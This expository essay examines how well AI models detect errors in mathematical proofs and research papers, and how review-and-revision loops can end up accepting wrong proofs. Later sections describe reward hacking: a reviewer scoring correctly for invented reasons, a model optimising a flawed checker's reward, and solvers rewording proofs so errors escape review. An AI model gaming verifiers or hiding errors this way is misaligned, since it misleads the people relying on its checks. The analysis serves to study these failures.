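Benchmarks mostly contain short proofs for problems with known solutions. Research papers are longer, and usually nobody has labelled their errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses 83 recent papers from ten scientific fields, containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 37 were in equations or proofs. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of the 91 errors, and only 6.1% of its objections matched a known error. These results date from spring 2025 and are weak evidence about current models.

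In October 2026, MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics, published a study called *Searching for errors in mathematical papers with GPT-6.1 Sol*. The model is newer than any in the benchmarks above. Its task was to extract the main theorems from mathematics preprints and look for explicit counterexamples, and each counterexample then went through verification and a severity rating. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, gives the results in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026):

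| Worst problem reported | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case (clear intent, but a literal gap) | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row represents 39 papers in the first group and two in the second. At the earlier rate, the second group would have had about eight, so the drop is probably more than chance. The larger numbers in the other rows support this.

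Gehrunger thinks the more likely explanation is that some authors now run an AI check before posting and fix what it finds. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this. Another possible explanation he gives is that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and models may be worse at detecting errors in AI-written arguments. More than a quarter of papers on the preprint site arXiv acknowledged AI use in those two months.

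The table fits the first explanation fairly well. Major errors fell by three quarters, minor errors by about half and edge cases by only a fifth, as one would expect if authors fix serious problems and leave trivial ones alone. But this is weak evidence, because AI-written papers might also differ in the kinds of errors they contain.

Recent papers are better if authors are fixing errors, but they may be no better if the errors are harder to see, in which case a low error count only shows that the reviewer found little. Even when authors use AI to fix errors, they remove those their own model can detect, so a similar model that reads the paper later will find few of the errors that remain. A different method may find more. Nie and colleagues report that theirs found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they reviewed, and that the company's internal models had overlooked these mistakes.

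The MathArena study also looked only for false theorems. A true theorem has no counterexample even when its proof is wrong, so the percentages don't measure how many proofs are wrong.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. One was in his own 2023 paper on semigroups, where the proof of Theorem 17 wrongly describes the kernels of certain maps. A co-author had independently found the same mistake a few months earlier. According to the AI, the theorem still seems to hold once the description is corrected, so a search for counterexamples would presumably have missed the error. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

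All five flags were real, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If only 55% of such flags were real, a set of five would still all be real about 5% of the time. Flags are useful in practice because they are quick to check. Castillo-Ramirez notes that he can verify in minutes that a lemma fails for $n = 2$, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

Castillo-Ramirez's result doesn't show how many errors the AI missed, as he points out. Suppose he checked 36 papers and the AI correctly flagged five. It would have found every faulty paper if only those five contained mistakes, but only a quarter of them if 20 did. The MathArena figures make it plausible that the AI missed some, because GPT-6.1 Sol reported at least a minor error in 36% of the earlier papers, which would be about 13 out of 36. His papers had passed peer review and came from particular fields, though,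 so fewer of them may well have contained errors. To measure how many errors the AI misses, he would have to run the same check on papers whose errors are already known, as Son and colleagues did.

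## Which ways of reviewing a proof catch more errors?

Most of the reviewers in these benchmarks read a whole proof and gave a verdict. Some research groups have built longer procedures that check the statement and the citations separately, or split the proof into parts and check those. These procedures seem to catch more errors, though the comparisons are small. A review can also fail if the reviewer gets a damaged copy of the proof.

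### What the reviewer is given

In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection of results from an internal model. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *Auditing an AI-Generated Mathematical Proof*, checked one chapter themselves and reported an error in one of its lemmas. They later withdrew the objection.

The chapter is about two players who play a game $n$ times. Let $W_i$ be the event that they win round $i$, and $W_D$ the event that they win every round in a set $D$. The proof builds up $D$ one round at a time, and continues as long as

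$$\frac{1}{n-|D|}\sum_{i\notin D} P(\overline{W_i}\mid W_D) > \delta.$$

The bar means "not", so the left side is the average chance of losing a remaining round, given that the players win all the rounds in $D$. If this average is above $\delta$, at least one remaining round has a chance of loss above $\delta$, and the proof adds that round to $D$.

Sienicki and Sienicki had worked from text that software extracted from the PDF, and the software had dropped the bar. Without it, the condition was about the average chance of *winning*, which doesn't guarantee that any round has a high chance of loss. In their counterexample, $\delta$ is 0.1 and there are two rounds. The players win both with probability 0.95 and otherwise lose both. The average chance of winning is 0.95, far above $\delta$, but the chance of losing each round is only 0.05. This refutes the damaged formula, but not the one OpenAI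 printed. When they checked the typeset page, they found that the error wasn't there, and they confirmed no errors in the other parts of the chapter they examined.

A fresh instance given the same extracted text would probably have raised the same objection. Asking more copies wouldn't help, because they would all read the same text. The risk also depends on the extraction software. *Benchmarking Document Parsers on Mathematical Formula Extraction from PDFs* (2025) tested more than 20 tools on 100 artificial pages with about 2,000 formulas and found that the tools varied widely in quality.

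It is safer to give the reviewer the LaTeX source, the code that produces the typeset paper, because it contains an explicit command for each bar. Sienicki and Sienicki also recommend checking the typeset page whenever an objection depends on a mark that extraction can lose, such as a bar, prime, exponent or inequality sign.

### How strictly to ask

The easiest way to change a review is to change the prompt. Jenne and colleagues told their reviewer to treat the proof as untrusted and to check that every hypothesis of every cited theorem holds. The reviewer could fill in minor routine details if it said so, but it could not silently repair a substantial gap. The last rule addresses the unnoticed gap-filling that Naik and colleagues described.

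*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, uses a stricter prompt. Its reviewer must reject a proof whenever it is in doubt or has noted any gap or "minor" concern about a step that the proof depends on. This rule would have stopped Gemini from passing the olympiad proof whose gap it judged not critical. But it would presumably also cause more of the over-strict rejections that Kong and colleagues found.

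Harsher wording therefore tends to reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections. To reduce one without increasing the other, a reviewer has to get better at telling valid steps from invalid ones, and longer procedures are meant to help with this.

### QED checks the foundations first

*QED* describes a system that writes and reviews proofs of open research problems. Separate calls to one model had produced frequent false acceptances, so its developers redesigned the review. The verifier is still a fresh instance that sees only the problem and the finished proof, but it now works through six phases:

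1. **Statement.** The verifier compares the original problem, word by word, with what the proof actually proves. Any discrepancy is a failure, such as a changed quantifier, an added assumption or a restriction to a special case.
2. **Completeness.** The proof must address every part of the problem with a real argument and not just a sketch.
3. **Citations.** For each one, the verifier checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, that the cited statement appears where the proof says it does, that the proof quotes it exactly, and that all its conditions hold.
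4. **Structure.** The proof must set out its subgoals as a tree. The verifier checks that the proof resolves each of them and that none depends on itself.
5. **Extra rules.** If experts have supplied further requirements, the verifier applies them.
6. **Line-by-line checking.** For each assertion, the verifier identifies the justification and what it depends on, checks the logic and any calculations, and marks the assertion as pass, fail or uncertain.

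The sixth phase is a separate stage that runs only if the proof passes the first five. The developers split the work because a single agent checking everything at once tended to miss critical problems. This order also saves money, because the system can reject a proof of the wrong theorem before checking 20 pages of calculation.

The citation phase seems particularly useful. The developers found that, without it, a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had errors, such as an invented theorem or a source that didn't contain the claim. In one test without this phase, a key step relied on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. A reviewer needs web access for most of these checks. In Lemmata's experiment, Gemini needed it to reject the doubtful theorem.

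A simpler check can find some invented references. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes a program that uses a model to extract each reference, then searches for it on arXiv. The reference passes if an author's surname appears in a search result or if more than half the words in the title match. The program sends the rest to a person. This test is deliberately lenient, and it doesn't check whether a real paper contains the theorem that the proof attributes to it. The paper also describes a scan for phrases such as "well-known" and "follows immediately", which often hide a missing argument. A model then judges each sentence that contains one.

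QED's verifier also has an advantage over an ordinary reviewer, because the prover must write in a format designed for checking. The prover has to state each cited theorem in full, mark the hardest original steps, and explain those steps in the most detail. When the developers removed the marking rule for two probability problems, the prover worked out the easier half of the proof and only sketched the harder half. A standalone version of the verifier can check proofs from elsewhere, but the results below come from the full system.

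### What 17 out of 17 means

The developers tested QED on 18 research projects from experts in several fields, using GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier. The verifier reviewed 214 candidate proofs in fresh sessions and accepted 17. Experts then reviewed those 17 and accepted them all. The result is impressive but easy to overinterpret.

*QED* calls this a false-positive rate of 0 out of 17, meaning the share of *accepted* proofs that were wrong. The false acceptance rates in Kong and colleagues' benchmark are the share of *wrong* proofs that a reviewer accepted. The two rates can be very different. If nearly all the proofs a reviewer sees are correct, few of the proofs it accepts will be wrong, even if it accepts 30% of the wrong ones.

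Seventeen is also a small number. If a share $p$ of accepted proofs were wrong, and the proofs were independent, the chance of finding no wrong ones among 17 would be $(1-p)^{17}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/17} \approx 0.16.$$

The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being wrong. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the proofs were not independent. Ten of the 13 successful runs the paper lists in the mode that plans a proof before writing it belong to a single project on fluid equations.

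Nobody reports how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. If all were wrong, the verifier made no mistakes. If 20 were correct, it rejected 20 of 37 correct proofs, or 54%. Many of the rejected proofs were probably early drafts, because QED sends a rejected proof back to the prover with the verifier's report.

The developers also didn't run a simpler reviewer on the same 214 proofs. In their comparisons, they removed parts of the system on two problems to see what went wrong with the proofs. So we can't tell how much of the improvement since their early attempts came from the six phases and how much from the proof format or better models.

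A statement check can't reveal that a problem's conditions are too weak, because it only compares the proof word by word with the problem as written. In one run, experts in inverse problems asked QED for a function satisfying a list of conditions. Using Claude Opus 4.6, QED produced one in the first round, with a proof that its verifier accepted. The experts then saw that the function was a degenerate case that met the conditions only because they had made them too weak. They strengthened the conditions, and QED found a function that satisfied the new ones.

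### Expanding every step

In strict step-level verification, Sun asks the reviewer to write out each step in more detail rather than judge whether it looks right. If the reviewer can't expand a step while following the same route to the same conclusion, the step may have a gap.

For each step, the reviewer writes down the assertion $a$ and sorts everything that supports it into three groups. The local context $\Gamma$ contains assumptions and earlier results from the proof itself. The external knowledge $\Sigma$ contains theorems from elsewhere, and the background $\mathcal{T}$ contains routine algebra and logic. The step is valid if

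$$\Gamma \cup \Sigma \vdash_{\mathcal{T}} a,$$

which means that $a$ follows from the statements in $\Gamma$ and $\Sigma$ by routine reasoning. The reviewer must state every item in $\Sigma$ exactly as the proof uses it, give a proof or a precise source, and explain why it applies.

A step stays open until all its support is in place, and the reviewer can split a step that covers too much. If the reviewer marks a step as flawed, a second prompt has it check whether the flaw is real. If it isn't, the step reopens. The program rejects the proof once the reviewer confirms a flaw, or after five attempts in a row without progress.

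A wrong proof by Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent, shows why expanding each step can help. One step relies on the claim that a quantity called the Euler characteristic doubles when one space covers another twice. To expand the step, the reviewer has to write down the general rule behind it, which is false for the infinite spaces in the proof. Without the expansion, the claim looks like a standard fact.

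The false proof of Cauchy's theorem fails at a different kind of step. Its first step, expanded, is that for each $h$ there is an $n$ that makes both remainders small. The next is that for each $n$, the middle term is small once $h$ is small enough. Both are true, so the reviewer can verify them. But the last step adds the three terms together, which needs a single $n$ and $h$ that make all three small, and nothing in $\Gamma$ guarantees that such a pair exists. That step stays open until the reviewer finds the powers of $x$, which show that it is flawed. The method works here only if the reviewer records exactly what each step established. If it copies "for large $n$" into the local context, the ambiguity remains and the reviewer may accept the last step.

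Sun tested the method on 21 proofs from First Proof, a public set of research-level problems. All the proofs came from models, and experts had judged 11 correct and 10 wrong. A rejection of a wrong proof counted only if the reviewer also found a faulty step. These are averages over three trials:

| Reviewer (all using GPT-5.4) | Correct proofs accepted, of 11 | Wrong proofs rejected, of 10 | Right overall, of 21 |
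|---|---|---|---|
| One overall review | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| One overall review, told to be strict | 7.3 | 8.0 | 15.3 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| Full step expansion | 8.0 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

Full step expansion was the only method that caught all 10 wrong proofs, but it also rejected three of the 11 correct ones (27%). The sentence-by-sentence reviewer made the same number of errors overall. Both methods marked steps as open, verified or flawed and had to confirm any flaws, but the sentence-by-sentence reviewer wrote ordinary comments instead of sorting the support for steps into groups. The sorting may therefore have only exchanged one false acceptance for one false rejection, and with so few proofs even that difference could be chance. Catching 10 out of 10 is compatible with missing up to about 26% of wrong proofs.

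The false rejections mostly came from conventions that the proofs left unstated. One proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem called positive semi-definite. The reviewer objected because that condition allows zeros on the diagonal, but specialists assume that the entries are positive for the matrices in question. Another proof needed a group to be linear. When Sun supplied that assumption and a reference solution, the reviewer raised an objection, withdrew it, and accepted the proof.

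The perfect score on wrong proofs didn't last either. Sun ran the method ten more times on a shortened version of Aletheia's wrong proof. It rejected the proof nine times, but once it marked the faulty step as verified on the first pass without checking it carefully. In some of the rejections, the reviewer wrongly objected that the faulty claim contradicted earlier lines. The claim was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction.

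Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single prompt to find "any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Sun suspects that Gemini's training data included discussions of these problems, which is plausible because they are public. Even so, the result makes this test weak evidence that a reviewer needs an elaborate procedure.

### Rewriting the proof before checking it

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, a model rewrites the proof before the review as a collection of blocks in ordinary mathematical prose. Each block is a triple $(P, c, \pi)$ of premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The rewritten version also records which blocks depend on which others, and no block may depend on itself, even indirectly.

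The same model then checks each block in a separate call. Each call includes only that block, the assumptions in force and the statements of any results the block uses, which the model takes as correct. If every block has at most $L$ characters and blocks are nested at most $D$ levels deep, a check needs at most roughly $L(L+D+1)$ characters, however long the whole proof is. This should reduce the loss of accuracy that long inputs cause.

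One olympiad solution showed that a set could not contain both a number $d$ and its negative $-d$. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, as the set $\{1, -2\}$ shows. The reviewer saw the mismatch when the earlier result was written out beside the lemma.

Checking the blocks can produce many trivial objections, so a final model call, the calibrator, compares the objections with the original proof to identify the genuine ones. When the researchers repeat the whole process several times, they count an error if any run finds it.

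ArxivMathGradingBench was built to test the method on real papers. It contains 100 mathematics preprints with 109 errors that their authors later disclosed. One author, for example, wrote that the proof of Lemma 5 is wrong and that nobody knows whether the main result is true. The reviewer received the uncorrected PDF and had to locate the errors. The method was compared with a single prompt asking the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, to referee the paper.

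The rewriting method found more of the known errors than the single prompt and raised fewer objections that matched none of them. But after eight runs, both methods had missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several unmatched objections per paper. Some of these objections may be real errors that the authors never disclosed, so we can't count them all as false alarms. The benchmark also contains no papers known to be correct, so we can't use it to measure how often the method would reject a correct paper. And an objection counts as a match if it is in the right place, even if the reason is wrong.

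A smaller test avoids some of these problems. It uses 16 First Proof solutions, 13 flawed and 3 correct, in which referees had found and explained 24 errors. Both methods used GPT-5.5 with web search and the same extra instructions to pin down definitions, check the hypotheses of cited theorems one at a time and look for counterexamples. With one run, the rewriting method found 66% of the errors and the single prompt found 54%, a difference of about three errors. About three quarters of each method's objections were right. More runs raised the rewriting method to 71% but hardly helped the single prompt.

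We still know little about how often the method rejects correct proofs, since three correct proofs are too few to measure this. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad-level proofs, the method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than the single prompt after eight runs. When judging whole proofs, it identified many more of the wrong ones, but its rejections were not consistently more reliable than the single prompt's.

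Its most obvious weakness is that a model rewriting a proof may leave out a necessary argument, which creates an error, or fix a mistake, which hides it. The researchers have a model compare the rewritten version with the original and send back any discrepancies. They allow three attempts for the olympiad proofs. If the third still contains discrepancies but has the right format, the review goes ahead.

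### Is it enough to split the proof up?

All of these methods divide the work into smaller checks, and the division itself may be why they catch more errors. Sun's results seem to support this, because plain sentence-by-sentence review did as well overall as full step expansion.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* reports contrary results on the olympiad-level proofs. When the model reviewed one step of the original proof at a time, with the whole solution visible, it raised fewer wrong objections than with the ordinary prompt but missed more errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as the ordinary prompt found in a single call. Hiding the rest of the solution made the results even worse. Reviewing the whole rewritten proof in one call worked better than the ordinary prompt.

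The two results may not conflict, because Sun's reviewer kept a record of its work as it moved through the proof, while the reviewer in the other experiment was a smaller model that judged each step in isolation. Together, the results suggest that a reviewer needs to know exactly what each step may assume, and that cutting a proof into pieces doesn't provide that information.

Reviewing a proof in pieces also requires checking that the pieces together prove the theorem. *Albilich* (2026), another system for mathematical research, uses a separate verifier for this. One verifier checks individual claims, and its approval covers only the claim it received. Another decides whether the approved claims prove the theorem, which is the kind of check Cauchy's false proof would need.

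Close reading also requires a way to dismiss bad objections. When the pseudo-formalisation researchers kept the block-by-block review but treated every objection as genuine, the results were worse than with the ordinary prompt. Sun's confirmation step also serves to filter out bad objections. Someone who asks a fresh instance to examine a proof line by line should expect some worthless objections and should check each one against the original text before changing the proof.

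## What happens when a proof is revised until the reviewer accepts it?

A user who receives a sound objection will usually send it back to the model and ask for a corrected proof. Many research systems automate this. A solver writes a proof and a fresh instance reviews it. The solver then revises the proof to meet the objections, and another fresh instance reviews the new version. This repeats until a version passes.

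Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a review-and-revision loop for olympiad problems. The model writes a solution, then gets a second allowance of reasoning to improve it, because the first attempt usually uses up its allowance. A reviewer lists the flaws it finds but must not fix them. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. An optional step removes mistaken objections before the model revises the solution. The program accepts a solution only after it passes five reviews.

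The loop produces better proofs. With any of three models, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. When the same models wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best, they scored between 21% and 38%. MathArena also tested the loop on a contest for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

It's less clear what a user can conclude from the final acceptance. Huang and Yang write that their reviewer rarely misses critical errors, but they base this on experience and give no error rates.

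### Why acceptance means less after revision

Suppose a first draft contains five errors, and the reviewer can see four of them. The reviewer rejects the draft, and the solver fixes those four. The next reviewer finds nothing wrong and accepts the proof. The proof still contains the fifth error, but the revision has removed the errors that would have led to its rejection.

Even when every review uses a fresh instance with no memory of earlier rounds, the solver is still editing the proof to satisfy copies of the same reviewer. The errors most likely to survive are the ones those copies all tend to miss.

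Revision can also make an error harder to see. Huang and Yang encourage the solver to reword its solution when it disagrees with an objection, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. This is sensible if the reviewer is wrong, but rewording may only hide the error if the objection is correct.

For example, a reviewer might object to the phrase "for large $n$" in the false proof of Cauchy's theorem. The solver could replace it with "Choose $n$ so that both remainders are below $\varepsilon/3$. With $n$ now fixed, take $h$ small enough that the middle term is also below $\varepsilon/3$." The error remains, because one of the remainders is evaluated at $x+h$, so $n$ still depends on $h$. But the proof looks more careful, because it now states the order of the choices.

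Making many attempts causes a separate problem. Let $c$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, and $w$ the chance that it is wrong in a way the reviewer can't see. Suppose the reviewer accepts both kinds and rejects everything else. If the program keeps making independent attempts until one passes, the chance that the accepted proof is wrong is

$$\frac{w}{c+w}.$$

On a hard problem $c$ is small, so most accepted proofs can be wrong even if invisible errors are rare. In this example, $w$ is 5% for both problems, while $c$ is 50% for the easy one and 1% for the hard one:

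| Problem | Attempts allowed | Correct proof accepted | Wrong proof accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Easy | 100 | 91% | 9% | almost never |
| Hard | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| Hard | 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

On the hard problem, the program usually reports failure after one attempt, as it should. If it is allowed 100 attempts, it nearly always returns a proof, usually a wrong one. When half the problems are easy and half are hard, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong rises from 16% with one attempt to 46% with 100, even though the reviewer is the same.

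Changing how the program chooses among proofs may not help much. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) compares scoring each proof separately with a tournament in which a model compares proofs in pairs, and finds that neither is consistently better.

### The Cognitive Well

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Cognitive Well" as a loop that settles on a wrong solution which both the solver and the reviewer consider basically correct. The reviewer may treat a fatal flaw as a minor slip. Dang and colleagues suspect that revision causes this, because each round makes the proof look better to a reviewer with limited computation. In a "Cognitive Plateau", by contrast, the reviewer keeps finding real flaws that the solver can't fix. A plateau wastes money, but the user knows that the proof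 has failed.

Dang and colleagues take their main example from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, in which Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran Huang and Yang's loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 advanced olympiad-style problems. They allowed up to 100 parallel runs per problem, each with up to 30 rounds of review and revision. The loop returned solutions to 28 of the 30 problems. Dang and colleagues say that the internal reviewer gave these solutions perfect scores, but that most of them were completely wrong.

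The experts' marks support this. The loop earned 24.8% of the available points, or about 52 out of 210. A complete solution earns 7 points, so at most seven of the 28 accepted solutions can have received full marks, which leaves at least 21 (75%) without full marks.

Dang and colleagues also ran the loop themselves and got a very different result. In a single run on the same 30 problems, the loop accepted solutions to 15 and failed to finish the other 15. An automatic grader gave 14 of the accepted solutions full marks and one zero, so about 7% of the acceptances were false.

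Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. One failure in 15 is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true share of up to about 28%, still far below 75%. The number of attempts probably explains some of the gap. Dang and colleagues' run left half the problems unfinished, while the larger experiment left only two. If the additional problems were mostly hard, then by the formula above, many of the additional acceptances would be wrong.

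But more attempts can't easily explain why the larger experiment had fewer correct solutions, at most seven compared with 14. The difference in grading probably contributed. Experts marked the larger experiment, while the smaller one was marked by an automatic grader that was itself built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it had a correct solution and marking guidelines to compare against. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this grader misses some of the false acceptances that the experts found. Some of the 14 solutions may therefore be wrong, and the 7% is probably too low. The 75% is better evidence about a loop with many retries on hard problems, but it shouldn't be applied to a single review of an ordinary proof.

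### A proof that admitted it was incomplete

In Dang and colleagues' run, the reviewer wrongly accepted only one solution, which it passed five times in a row even though the text stated that the solution was incomplete. The problem asked for all functions with a certain property. The solution proved two partial results but, by its own account, could not rule out one remaining kind of function.

Dang and colleagues then gave this solution to the same reviewer 20 more times, and it accepted the solution six times. When they deleted the statement that the proof was incomplete, the reviewer accepted it in none of 20 reviews. They conclude that this statement led the reviewer to check only whether the partial results were true, not whether they solved the original problem.

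The two prompts seem to have combined badly. Huang and Yang tell the solver to present rigorous partial results if it can't find a complete solution, which is a good way to discourage bluffing. But they tell the reviewer to judge a solution correct only if every step is rigorously justified, and a partial solution can meet that standard without solving the problem.

If the reviewer's true acceptance rate for this text is 30%, the text will pass five independent reviews with probability $0.3^5$, or about one in 400. But if 100 parallel runs each submitted a similar solution once, the chance that at least one would pass is about 22%. It would be higher if the runs could try again.

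This case is weak evidence that revision hides subtle errors, since the gap was stated openly in the solution. A check that the proof answers the whole question, like the one in QED's review, should catch such a gap. A model that changes the question without saying so is more dangerous, and *QED* reports that models sometimes did this.

### A strict reviewer or an accurate one

Because a false acceptance ends the loop and a false rejection only causes another round, Dang and colleagues designed a strict grader that treats a proof as "guilty until proven innocent". They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on GraderBench, their name for the 1,000 olympiad solutions that Naik and colleagues used as IMO-GradingBench. A solution counts as correct if people gave it at least 6 marks out of 7, and as accepted if the grader gave it at least 6.

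| Grader | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Right mark category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Strict, shown three earlier attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| Standard, shown a correct reference solution | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The last column shows how often the grader and the human marker put a solution in the same category, out of four. The standard grader matches the human marker twice as often as the strict one does. It is also given a reference solution, but it accepts nearly twice as many wrong solutions. Dang and colleagues report that the strict grader works best inside their loop, even though it looks worst as a marker.

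The middle row is relevant to what a fresh reviewer should see. The three attempts came from the loop's own work on the same problem, and the researchers hoped they would help the grader understand the problem. The attempts helped it recognise correct solutions but also made it accept more wrong ones. This resembles the leniency that researchers worry about when a reviewer can see the session history. We can't tell from the experiment whether the attempts misled the grader or just made it less strict overall.

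A reviewer can also be too strict. If it keeps rejecting a correct proof, the solver may damage the proof while trying to fix errors that don't exist. The loop reduces this risk by keeping earlier versions and returning the best one if nothing passes.

### Taking the lemmas out of the proof

Dang and colleagues' main remedy is to stop reviewing the whole proof when the loop gets stuck. Their procedure works as follows:

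1. The model writes about four solutions, and separate instances grade them. A solution that receives a perfect score three times is accepted.
2. If none is accepted, the model picks out up to three statements that the best attempts depend on. It writes each as a self-contained conjecture, along with its negation.
3. Fresh instances, which don't see the original proof, try to prove the conjecture, while others try to prove its negation. Graders check both attempts.
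4. If exactly one side succeeds, the program saves that result as a lemma. If both or neither succeed, it records the conjecture as unresolved.
5. New solvers receive the saved lemmas and try the problem again. One solver starts without them, so that the attempts don't all follow the same idea.

The false proof of Cauchy's theorem shows why it is useful to ask for a proof of the negation. It assumes that if a series of continuous functions converges at every point of an interval, then for each $\varepsilon$ a single $N$ works at every point. An instance asked to prove this claim might produce another convincing but false argument, while one asked to disprove it has a reason to look for a counterexample, which the powers of $x$ provide.

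Suppose that, for a false lemma, the graders accept a bad proof 20% of the time, and the instance trying to disprove it finds an accepted disproof 70% of the time. If these events are independent, the false lemma is saved only when a bad proof is accepted and no disproof is, which happens $0.2 \times 0.3$, or 6%, of the time. Trying to disprove the lemma would help less if the same misconception made a bad proof look right and the counterexample hard to find.

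Like Sun's step expansion, the method works only if the model states each lemma precisely, and someone still has to check that the lemmas together prove the theorem.

With Gemini 3.0 Pro, the procedure scored 67.1% on the 30 advanced problems, at an average cost of about $31 per problem. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, experts gave it more than twice the marks that Huang and Yang's loop had received with the same model. But the procedure also used a different grader and different prompts, so lemma extraction may not explain the whole difference.

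To isolate the effect of the lemma step, the researchers removed it on problems that the full procedure had solved with at least one proven conjecture, and allowed the same number of tokens. On one problem, the internal grader then gave 6 out of 7 to a completely incorrect solution. In the appendix's wider selection, six problems scored below full marks without the lemma step, and five of those scored 0 or 1.

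These results suggest that the lemma step helps, but the test is biased in its favour. The researchers chose problems on which the full procedure had succeeded, and success varies from run to run, so even a second run of the full procedure would probably have failed on some of them. A fair comparison would rerun both versions on all 30 problems.

### Training a solver to satisfy a reviewer

The loops above don't change the solver's weights. In DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues instead trained a proof writer using a reviewer's score as its reward. This could strengthen the same effect, because training favours whatever the reviewer accepts, including errors it can't detect.

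The reviewer was first trained to match experts' scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. But it could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. A second model, the meta-verifier, was therefore trained to check whether the reviewer's objections were real. The average quality of the reviews, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the reviewer's scores for proofs were no less accurate.

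As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the reviewer needed new training examples. In the last two rounds of training, models produced all the labels. They reviewed each proof many times and labelled it correct if no review found a flaw that the meta-verifier confirmed. This saves human effort, but an error that every review misses becomes an example of a correct proof, which could teach the reviewer to keep missing it. The researchers report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but the models could still miss a rare kind of error every time.

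*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model was trained against an imperfect automatic checker. The checker's reward rose while the model's answers became less correct, and a correction based on audits of the answers reversed the trend. The study shows that optimizing for a checker's approval can be harmful, but it isn't about reviewing prose proofs.

For the hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 reviews. Experts judged that it fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 reviews, and for the others, it typically identified the real flaws in its proofs.

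*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that gives similar evidence. The system used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model to write proofs for the 2026 olympiad. Two of the versions each reviewed every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 reviews gave it full marks. Official graders awarded 30 points out of 42, while the internal reviewers and a separate jury of models each estimated about 32.

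The excess came entirely from two problems, on which the official graders gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot in model-based review, but it was fairly mild. The other four problems account for 28 of the 32 estimated points, so the two weak proofs can't have received the unanimous full marks needed for acceptance. Strict, repeated review can evidently work well on olympiad problems, at least when the solver has a good chance of finding a correct proof.

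### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

On open research problems, that chance is usually much lower. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's revision loop, on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's questions (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia's internal reviewer passed 212 solutions as potentially correct.

Mathematicians then checked these solutions. They set aside 12 as ambiguous and reached a definite verdict on the other 200:

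| Verdict | Solutions | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the mathematicians in the first round of checking were not specialists in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to narrow the list. Some of these verdicts may therefore be wrong, but a few errors would not change the overall result.

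The 68.5%, like QED's 0 out of 17, is a share of the accepted solutions, so it isn't a false acceptance rate. Nobody reports how many of the 488 problems without an accepted solution had a correct one that the reviewer rejected. If none did, Aletheia's reviewer accepted a wrong solution on 137 of the 625 problems that Aletheia failed to solve and that had a clear outcome, or 22%. If some did, the rate was higher.

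Much of the sharp contrast with Aletheia's 93% on olympiad-level problems may come from the low chance of solving an open problem. When correct proofs are rare, a reviewer that rejects most wrong proofs can still accept more wrong proofs than there are correct ones.

Unlike the other failures, the 50 solutions to unintended problems arose mostly because technical terms had more than one valid meaning, though some statements in the database were also faulty. Aletheia didn't have the website's conventions, so it often used the wrong meaning. Its internal reviewer presumably lacked them too, and more rounds of review could not have supplied them.

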